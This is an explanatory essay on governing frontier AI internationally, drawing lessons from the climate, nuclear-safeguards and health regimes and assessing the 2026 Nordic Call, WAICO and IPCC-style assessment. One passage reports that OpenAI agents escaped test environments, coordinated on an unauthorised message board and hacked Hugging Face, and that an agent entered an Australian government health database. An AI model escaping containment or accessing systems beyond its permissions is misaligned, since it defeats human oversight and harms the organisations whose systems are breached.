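# Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and global health governance for governing advanced AI

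## The climate, nuclear and health regimes, and what exists for AI

The international governance of advanced AI is the set of rules and institutions through which states manage, or might one day manage, the risks and benefits of the most capable AI systems. Not much of it exists yet. Since 2023, people who want more of it have looked for models in the climate agreements, the system of nuclear safety and safeguards, and the global health bodies. Political scientists call each of these a regime, meaning the treaties, organisations, standards and habits states use to manage one problem together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems companies build on them.

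None of the three regimes has anything like a world regulator. States have kept most of the power, and the regimes differ in the few powers that states have given to international bodies.

### Climate

The climate regime began in 1988, when two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess published research. The IPCC does no research of its own and may not tell governments which policies to adopt. In 1992 states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which gave them a common aim, a duty to report and a yearly conference, but no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did impose limits, but only on industrialised states, which had to bring their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified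 it, Canada announced its exit in 2011, and developing countries, including China, had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states no longer negotiate one another's targets. Each state sets its own, reports on it and submits a new one every five years, an arrangement called pledge and review. The agreement binds states to follow these steps but not to hit their targets, and its compliance committee may not punish them. The United States left Paris for the second time in January 2026, and announced in the same month that it would also leave the convention and the IPCC.

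The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, usually comes up in discussions of climate, largely because it worked. Every UN member state has joined. The protocol sets binding dates for phasing out each group of chemicals, restricts trade in them with states outside the treaty, and allows the parties to tighten the schedule as the science changes. A fund helps poorer states with the cost of switching. States have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol covers. Its negotiators had an easier problem than climate negotiators because a small number of firms made the chemicals, and those firms could sell substitutes.

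### Nuclear

Nuclear officials distinguish between safety, security and safeguards, which writers on AI often conflate. Safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their effects. Security means protecting against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The distinction matters because international inspectors have strong powers only over safeguards.

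The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology, publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material. Its safety standards bind states only in projects that the agency assists, and the agency cannot order a government to shut a reactor. Its inspectors enter a country under a safeguards agreement with that country. Most of these agreements exist because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports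 the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Reactor safety falls under a much less intrusive treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Each party writes a report on the safety of its nuclear power plants, normally every three years, and the other parties read it and ask questions at a meeting. The convention does not provide for inspectors or penalties. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an agency that conducts intrusive inspections or one that publishes voluntary standards, and its supporters do not always say which.

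### Health

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, has an assembly of member states with the unusual power to adopt regulations that bind every member except those that opt out in time. The assembly has used this power mainly for the International Health Regulations, whose current version dates from 2005. States must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may amount to an international emergency. WHO's director-general may then declare an emergency and recommend measures, but may not order them, and WHO cannot send a team into a country that refuses one. After COVID-19, states negotiated a Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted in May 2025. Its text rules out any WHO authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. The negotiators left their hardest question, what countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should get in return,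 to an annex that states had to settle before the agreement could open for signature. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

Two other health bodies fund programs rather than set rules. Gavi, an alliance founded in 2000, pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Global Fund, founded in 2002, gives grants to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Governments sit on both boards alongside foundations, companies and civil society groups. Neither body can bind a state beyond the conditions of a grant.

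### How companies make frontier AI, and who controls it

A developer trains a frontier model on a very large collection of text, code, images and other data, using tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At each step the model predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next fragment and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that prediction more accurate. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. In later rounds of training, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and for answering in the ways the developer wants. The usual measure of the scale of training is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used.

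Developers don't write a model's weights by hand, and nobody can yet read them well enough to predict what the model will do. Developers find out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. This is one reason proposals for AI rules focus so much on who runs the tests and how much access the testers get.

Few organisations can train a frontier model. The leaders are American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. All of them rely on a small number of suppliers. Nvidia and a handful of others design the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Because the suppliers are so few, governments can put pressure on them, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced AI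 chips to China since 2022.

The finished model is harder to control. Its weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A company can withdraw a model at any time if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not after publishing them, because copies will be on machines it doesn't know about. Thieves who copy the file leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it might with plutonium.

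A government can have a great deal of control over an AI model while its weights stay on a company's servers, as the US did in June 2026. According to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, the US Commerce Secretary placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff. The reported cause was a weakness that Amazon researchers had found in the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users regained access on 1 July. No foreign government had a say in these decisions, and the US government had no general licensing law for frontier models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had set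 up a voluntary 30-day review before release for some frontier systems.

### Borrowing from the older regimes

The best-known proposal to borrow from these regimes is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published in May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They argued that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model and how it secured it. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable.

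The body OpenAI proposed would be considerably stronger than the IAEA, which inspects nuclear material to see whether states are diverting it but does not license reactors or decide how many a country may run. OpenAI's proposal applies the IAEA's best-known feature, its inspections, to safety, where states have never given the agency comparable powers.

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. At the Security Council the following month, he also cited the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, as models.

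Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, asked the more useful question of what jobs need doing, and came up with four institutions where OpenAI had one:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate. The difficulty is that the science of AI risk is young and easily politicised.
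- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Here the models include the IAEA and the civil aviation body. It would have to keep up with a fast-moving technology and persuade the important states to take part.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI through a partnership of governments and companies, as Gavi does with vaccines. Wider access could also put dangerous capabilities into more hands.
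- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for joint work on safety, on the pattern of large scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them.

The list helps because it lets each institution be judged separately as a model for AI. Someone can think an IPCC for AI is sensible and an IAEA for AI is hopeless, or the reverse, without having to choose one model for the whole regime. Researchers in China and Europe have also worked together on international AI governance. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

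*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), gave an early caution about the nuclear model by noting that arms control was itself in decline: the United States had left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia had suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals. IAEA safeguards are separate from these treaties and have survived many such disputes, but they mostly constrain states that have no nuclear weapons. Frontier AI is concentrated mainly in the United States and China, so rules for it would have to constrain the strongest powers themselves. The record of arms control may therefore be more relevant to AI than the record of safeguards.

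### The Call of September 2026

Three years after OpenAI's post, the idea reached heads of government. On 21 September 2026, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Stubb's office published it with 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most are European, but the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

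The signatories demand that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also demand that governments coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

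Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates what the text proposes. The institution would "enable" verification and convene states, which is less than carrying out verification or restricting a model. The wording could describe a strong agency or a secretariat that only hosts meetings. The Call binds nobody, founds no agency and does not specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

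The newspaper also listed the United States, China, Britain and France as notable absentees. Two days later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. The four absentees should therefore not all be counted as opponents.

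Incidents that summer partly explain the timing. According to the Center, the UN's new scientific panel on AI had just described an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, the panel said, the agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

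Some critics thought the Call was too slow a response. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before, cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, by threatening prison terms or fines in the billions. His point about speed is fair, but domestic enforcement depends on the will of the governments that host the companies, and the most important of them had just made its position clear.

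### The United States, China and everyone else

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any global scheme of control, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the message to the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that the United States will discuss AI with other countries but does not want the talks to lead to global governance, and believes each nation should legislate for its own people. Kratsios pointed to his government's work at home, such as testing new models with the leading developers. Trump presented AI as a race with China that the United States was winning, and said he would not stifle the technology's growth. The US position allows narrow deals, such as Washington's agreement with Beijing on a channel for AI incidents, but it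 rules out an international inspectorate, which could inspect little without access to the American companies.

The heads of those companies asked for more than their government did. Altman asked the Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. Altman's requests, as Xinhua reported them, were more modest than the authority he described in 2023, which would have had powers over deployment.

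China is more supportive of international institutions, particularly the UN. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a stronger voice, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also attacked exclusive technological blocs and defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* treated these remarks as aimed at the United States. The Irish Times, in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is weaker than support for inspections of Chinese developers.

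China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The United States has not joined, although China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited it in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

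SESEC, a European office that follows standards in China, described WAICO's design in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO has three priorities: training people and building capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's work. Reducing risk is among its stated aims, but none of these priorities involves testing or inspecting frontier models. In Ho and colleagues' terms, WAICO looks far more like a Collaborative than a Governance Organisation. SESEC left open whether members will shape the rules or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The second outcome is a reasonable worry because most members have little AI industry of their own. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the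 Nordic leaders' Call, so at least some governments see no need to choose between the two.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models helps explain WAICO's appeal. Countries without frontier developers worry about dangerous AI, but they also worry about having no AI, or losing access if a foreign official changes his mind. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran's delegate called for fair and affordable access to models, computing power and infrastructure, the Tehran Times reported in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under sanctions and has its own reasons for asking, but milder versions of the demand are common. Guterres told the audience in Shanghai in July that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

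The UN now has a forum on AI governance open to all its members, as well as a scientific panel, and a separate series of AI summits has run since 2023. Governments and companies still disagree on such basic matters as the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, as the Center on International Cooperation observed in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The access on offer also falls short of demand. The signatories of the Call want every region to have expertise and trusted evaluation, meaning the ability to check models, whereas Iran asked for the models and the chips. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar gap in the 1960s, because a civil nuclear programme gives a country some of the skills and materials for a bomb. They closed it by trading access for inspections. Neither the Call nor WAICO includes such a trade.

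## How to test whether an institutional feature will transfer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's trade of access for inspections is the sort of thing AI negotiators might want to copy, and many writers have already gone to nuclear history for ideas. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for papers and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or barely engaged with a nuclear case. The rest fell into four problem areas:

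- The early years of a new technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would not hold rivals back for long, so developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI.
- Security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.
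- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a favourite model here, but most of the works also stress its limits, including the difficulty of monitoring software.
- Domestic safety rules. This is a newer and more hopeful group. One borrowed idea is that developers should have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a level set in advance.

Hatz argues that an analogy between AI and nuclear technology can be useful without close similarity, although critics often object that the two are too different to compare. The analogy gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes ambitious ideas respectable, since governments in the 1940s seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

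She is right about the vocabulary and the ambition, although an idea that governments once took seriously may still be a bad one. Warnings need more similarity between the cases than she allows. For example, according to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for that international body, as an attempt to cement American dominance. This is a warning for AI only if China would see an American-led scheme the same way. It probably would, but the evidence for that has to come from China today. Her selection rules matter too, because a sample of people who set out to draw lessons from nuclear history will over-represent those who think it has lessons to offer.

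Anyone who wants to copy a nuclear institution for AI is claiming that what works for uranium will also work for AI. Similarity between the two matters only in the respects that make the institution work.

### A procedure

To find those respects, it helps to take one feature at a time and go through four steps.

1. Name the feature precisely. "Inspections" is too vague to test. "Inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the result with the state's accounts" is precise enough.
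2. State the job it does. These inspections warn other states that a government may be diverting material to weapons. They don't make reactors safer.
3. List the conditions that let it do that job. Inspectors must be able to measure the material, for instance, and the state must let them in.
4. Check each condition for AI.

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" often argue that AI needs someone to check it, as the IAEA checks nuclear programs, without examining whether the conditions the IAEA relies on also hold for AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses nuclear safeguards as a model for AI, warns that such proposals can end up copying the institution's form without the knowledge it depends on.

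Six conditions explain a good deal of what the older regimes have and haven't managed to do. They are the transfer conditions:

1. Regulators can count or measure the thing they regulate.
2. It passes through few suppliers.
3. The parties agree on the harm.
4. Checking does not expose secrets worth more than the assurance it gives.
5. The international body can reach those who must comply.
6. The thing changes more slowly than the rule.

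Few features need all six. The IPCC summarises published research, so secrets hardly matter to it.

### Checking the conditions for AI

Nuclear materials give off distinctive signatures, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of the materials on a routine visit. Software leaves nothing comparable, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would fail for that reason. Their argument is strong for a finished model but weaker for the chips that trained it, which inspectors can count. Hidden chips are still harder to find than hidden uranium because they aren't radioactive. A model's abilities are even harder to measure. An evaluation may reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result can also mean that the testers didn't know how to bring the ability out.

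Chips also come from few suppliers, at least for now. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips meet this condition. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. This suggests that control over chips is temporary. Temporary control can still be worth having, but an institution that depends on it should have a plan for when it ends.

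Agreement on the harm looks harder to get. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have since given governments something concrete to worry about, but the United States and China may be worried about different things. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, describes superintelligence as a prize in the competition between the two countries and as an existential risk "should the race be lost". Governments facing the loss of the ozone layer feared the same harm, but the United States and China don't if each mainly fears that the other will win.

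The need to protect secrets makes cooperation harder even between governments that want it. Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz includes, examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. He found that more complex technologies took more trust to share, because each side risked giving away sensitive information. Disclosing the number of chips in a building carries fairly little risk, but an evaluator with full access to a frontier model could take a copy of the weights.

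Private ownership of AI, which many critics also point out, is less of an obstacle than it seems. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. But private companies own nuclear power plants too, and the IAEA reaches them through their governments. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it holds states responsible for what their companies do. Reaching companies this way becomes difficult when the home government doesn't want to act. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states are wary of regulating AI aggressively in case innovation moves elsewhere. That wariness seems a bigger barrier than private ownership.

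AI most clearly fails the last condition. It took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority, but the properties of uranium did not change in that time. A limit on training compute can go out of date within a year or two as developers learn to get more from each operation. Rules for AI will therefore need to give someone the authority to update such limits without renegotiating the treaty.

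### Was there ever a hard line?

The objection that AI is general-purpose applies across these conditions. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. AI has no such lines, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

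Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states negotiated the line between peaceful and military nuclear uses rather than the technology determining it, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it lies. Disagreement between other sources supports her. Klyman and Piliero say that the two bomb-making processes have no peaceful purpose, whereas the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* classes separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as materials with both civilian and military uses.

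Röhrlich adds that several of the people who shaped the early nuclear order thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. His list included Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, none of which built one. Pessimism about controlling a technology can therefore be wrong even when well-informed people share it.

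But the negotiators had a number to negotiate over. Two governments that disagree about the right enrichment percentage can still agree on how to measure it. For AI, regulators could use training compute, which is measurable but only loosely related to danger, or capabilities, which are more closely related to danger but hard to measure. So the historians' reply counters the claim that nobody can set a limit for AI, but it doesn't show that the limit would hold. A ban on a specific use, such as developing biological weapons, looks more promising than a ban on a general category of dangerous AI.

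### How many countries have to cooperate

A feature can also fail to transfer because it solves the wrong kind of cooperation problem. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples. Everyone benefits from such goods whether or not they contribute, so countries are tempted to let others provide them.

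The economist Scott Barrett distinguished three kinds of public good in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). With a total-effort good, the world gets the sum of what all countries contribute. With a weakest-link good it gets only the smallest contribution, and with a single-best-effort good it gets the largest.

Climate and ozone protection are total-effort goods. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and each country tends to cut emissions too little because it counts only its own share of the benefit. Small countries can stay out of an agreement without doing much harm. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*

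Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to eliminate it can reinfect the rest. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, a return that Barrett calculates as 459 to 1. It still nearly failed, because some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help and rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly required.

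The knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a single-best-effort good, because only one laboratory has to succeed. If the country that gains most would gain more than the work costs, it will probably pay for the work by itself, as happened with the polio vaccines developed in the United States. If no single country would gain that much but the combined benefit to all countries exceeds the cost, they have to pool their money, as they did for CERN.

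The nuclear regime has no clear place in Barrett's scheme. Safeguards are closest to a weakest-link problem, because one state with a secret bomb programme can frighten its neighbours even if every other state is honest. Nuclear safety is also partly a weakest-link problem, since fallout crosses borders, but the country that has the accident usually suffers most and so has its own reasons to prevent one.

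AI risks don't all fall into one category either. Safety research looks like a single best effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to tell whether a model was deceiving its testers, everyone could use it. That is the argument for the joint AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often improves capabilities too, so governments may prefer to keep the results to themselves. Even a shared discovery would protect people only if developers used it, so protection would still depend on the weakest link.

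Keeping dangerous model weights off the internet is a weakest-link problem from the start, because a single release defeats the effort. It is easier than eradicating smallpox in that only the few organisations able to train or steal such a model need to cooperate, whereas eradication needed every country. More organisations will be able to do so as training gets cheaper, which is a reason to begin early.

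Total effort fits harms that build up gradually, such as AI-assisted fraud, where each developer's precautions help a little. It fits catastrophic misuse badly, which is the main weakness of a proposal in the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would trade permits for frontier computing power, and regulators would rely on random audits and rising penalties without trying to police every training run. A carbon market can still work with some cheating because the emissions without permits are a small part of the total. But if one unaudited training run produces a model that helps someone start a pandemic, compliance by other developers does little to offset the harm.

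A moratorium on some kind of AI is different again, because it requires states to refrain from something they want to do. Barrett gave mutual restraint its own chapter in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly argues that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial, and that Barrett stretched it too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Not every government regards slower AI development as a benefit, and calling it a public good won't persuade those that don't.

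### A worked example: the uranium bank

The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of ordinary reactor fuel, and keeps it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, that is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. The agency's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the stock was complete by the end of 2019. Voluntary contributions of $150 million cover the estimated costs for 20 years, The Times of Central Asia reports. The donors include the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation.

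A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power plant and the state has failed to find fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a recent agency finding that it has not diverted declared material, and no safeguards issue before the board. It pays the full cost of restocking, and it may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without permission.

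When the bank opened in 2017, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said it was meant to guarantee a supply for countries unable to enrich uranium, Power Technology reported. The bank is therefore a form of insurance, and it may also help with non-proliferation, because a country that trusts its fuel supply has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. But buyers don't have to give up enrichment, and the IAEA says the bank doesn't affect their right to develop it. It is hard to know how much the bank helps, because a state may feel reassured without ever buying fuel.

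Several things make the arrangement possible. Uranium can be stored for decades, and the same material can fuel the most common type of reactor. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The agency already had inspectors who could check whether a buyer had followed the rules. An international body owns the stock, so a supplier in a dispute with a customer cannot simply cut that customer off.

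The closest AI equivalent of the uranium bank would be a reserve data centre in a neutral country, where states could run models if they lost access to computing power elsewhere. It would work better than the uranium bank in one respect, because the chips would never leave the data centre and the operator could stop a customer who broke the rules. But donors would have to replace the chips every few years as they became outdated. The operator could not easily tell what a customer was doing without looking at the customer's data, which a health ministry might refuse to allow. The United States could also attach conditions to the chips when it licensed their export. A country with no model of its own would need access to a model as well as the computing power to run it.

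A reserve of model access would deal with that last difficulty. Developers would deposit copies of their weights with an international agency, which would run them for any country that lost access. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the obvious argument for such a reserve, but a reserve copy would have had the same weak safeguards that reportedly prompted the shutdown. Reactor fuel doesn't raise this problem, because a supplier's refusal to sell it doesn't suggest that the fuel is unsafe. An AI agency would need its own evaluators to decide whether a government had cut off a model for political reasons or for safety. Developers would also have to hand over their most valuable secret, and the deposited model would be well behind the frontier within a year.

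A more modest version looks feasible. The agency could contract with developers in several countries for a fixed amount of access to older, well-tested models, and reserve it for hospitals and other essential services. The developers would keep their weights, and no single government could cut off every supplier. Countries can already download capable open-weight models, mostly Chinese, so the reserve would mainly help those that lack the chips or staff to run them. It would insure countries against losing access but give them little reason not to develop their own models. The agency also couldn't require a clean inspection record before helping, as the IAEA does, because there are no international AI inspections.

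## Agreeing on the evidence

AI governance has copied the IPCC more closely than any other part of the older regimes. Two bodies now assess the evidence on AI for governments, and their designers kept some of the IPCC's methods and deliberately dropped others. Anyone can read climate science in the journals, so much of the IPCC's authority comes from its procedure.

### How the IPCC writes an assessment

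Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate experts for a scoping meeting, and those experts draft the outline of an assessment. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree on the scope, timetable and budget. They therefore help to choose the questions before any author starts work.

IPCC officers pick the authors, mainly from lists that governments and observer organisations submit. They look for a range of scientific views and a mix of regions. Each author team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally more. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest complete one, the IPCC chose 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations (IPCC, 2024). All of them volunteer their time.

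The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) requires its authors to set out any disagreement that has serious scientific support. They also state their confidence in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

Any outside expert can sign up to comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Governments comment once more on the final version of the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment, about 278 for each author and editor. Only about 14,000 of them came in the final government round. The authors had to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC published the comments and answers with the final reports.

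Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until they agree on the wording. The IPCC (2024) relies on the authors to keep changes consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments accept the full report, which runs to thousands of pages, without debating it line by line.

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle took nearly seven and a half years, from October 2015 to the synthesis report in March 2023. It took longer than expected, partly because of COVID-19, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023). The work is also growing. Between the fourth and sixth assessments, the climate literature grew by more than 500% and the number of review comments by more than 260%, according to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023).

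### What government approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to dispute its findings later. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former IPCC officers quoted in the book chapter *Governmental Approval*, considered this shared ownership a key reason for the reports' influence. They helped run the process, so they were hardly neutral, but how the reports have been used supports their view. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), IPCC findings contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them.

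The same powers let governments slow the work down. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the three main volumes of the IPCC's next assessment by 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will take stock of their progress. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that have resisted. In October 2026 governments failed to agree on a timetable for the sixth time since 2024 (Asianet Newsable, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, 2026). On 4 December they settled the 2027 budget but again put off the decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in March (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

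Some oil exporters may want the science to arrive late. But Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya at the IPCC, also has a point when she argues that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the deadlines or to take leave from their paid jobs. An AI assessment has to move much faster than the IPCC, so it will have a worse version of this problem.

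### The ozone panels

The parties to the Montreal Protocol get more practical advice. The protocol requires them to reassess their controls at least every four years, and three expert panels supply the evidence. One panel studies the ozone layer, and another studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, tells governments which substitutes exist for each use of a chemical, how well they work and what they cost. Many of its experts come from the industries that make or use the chemicals.

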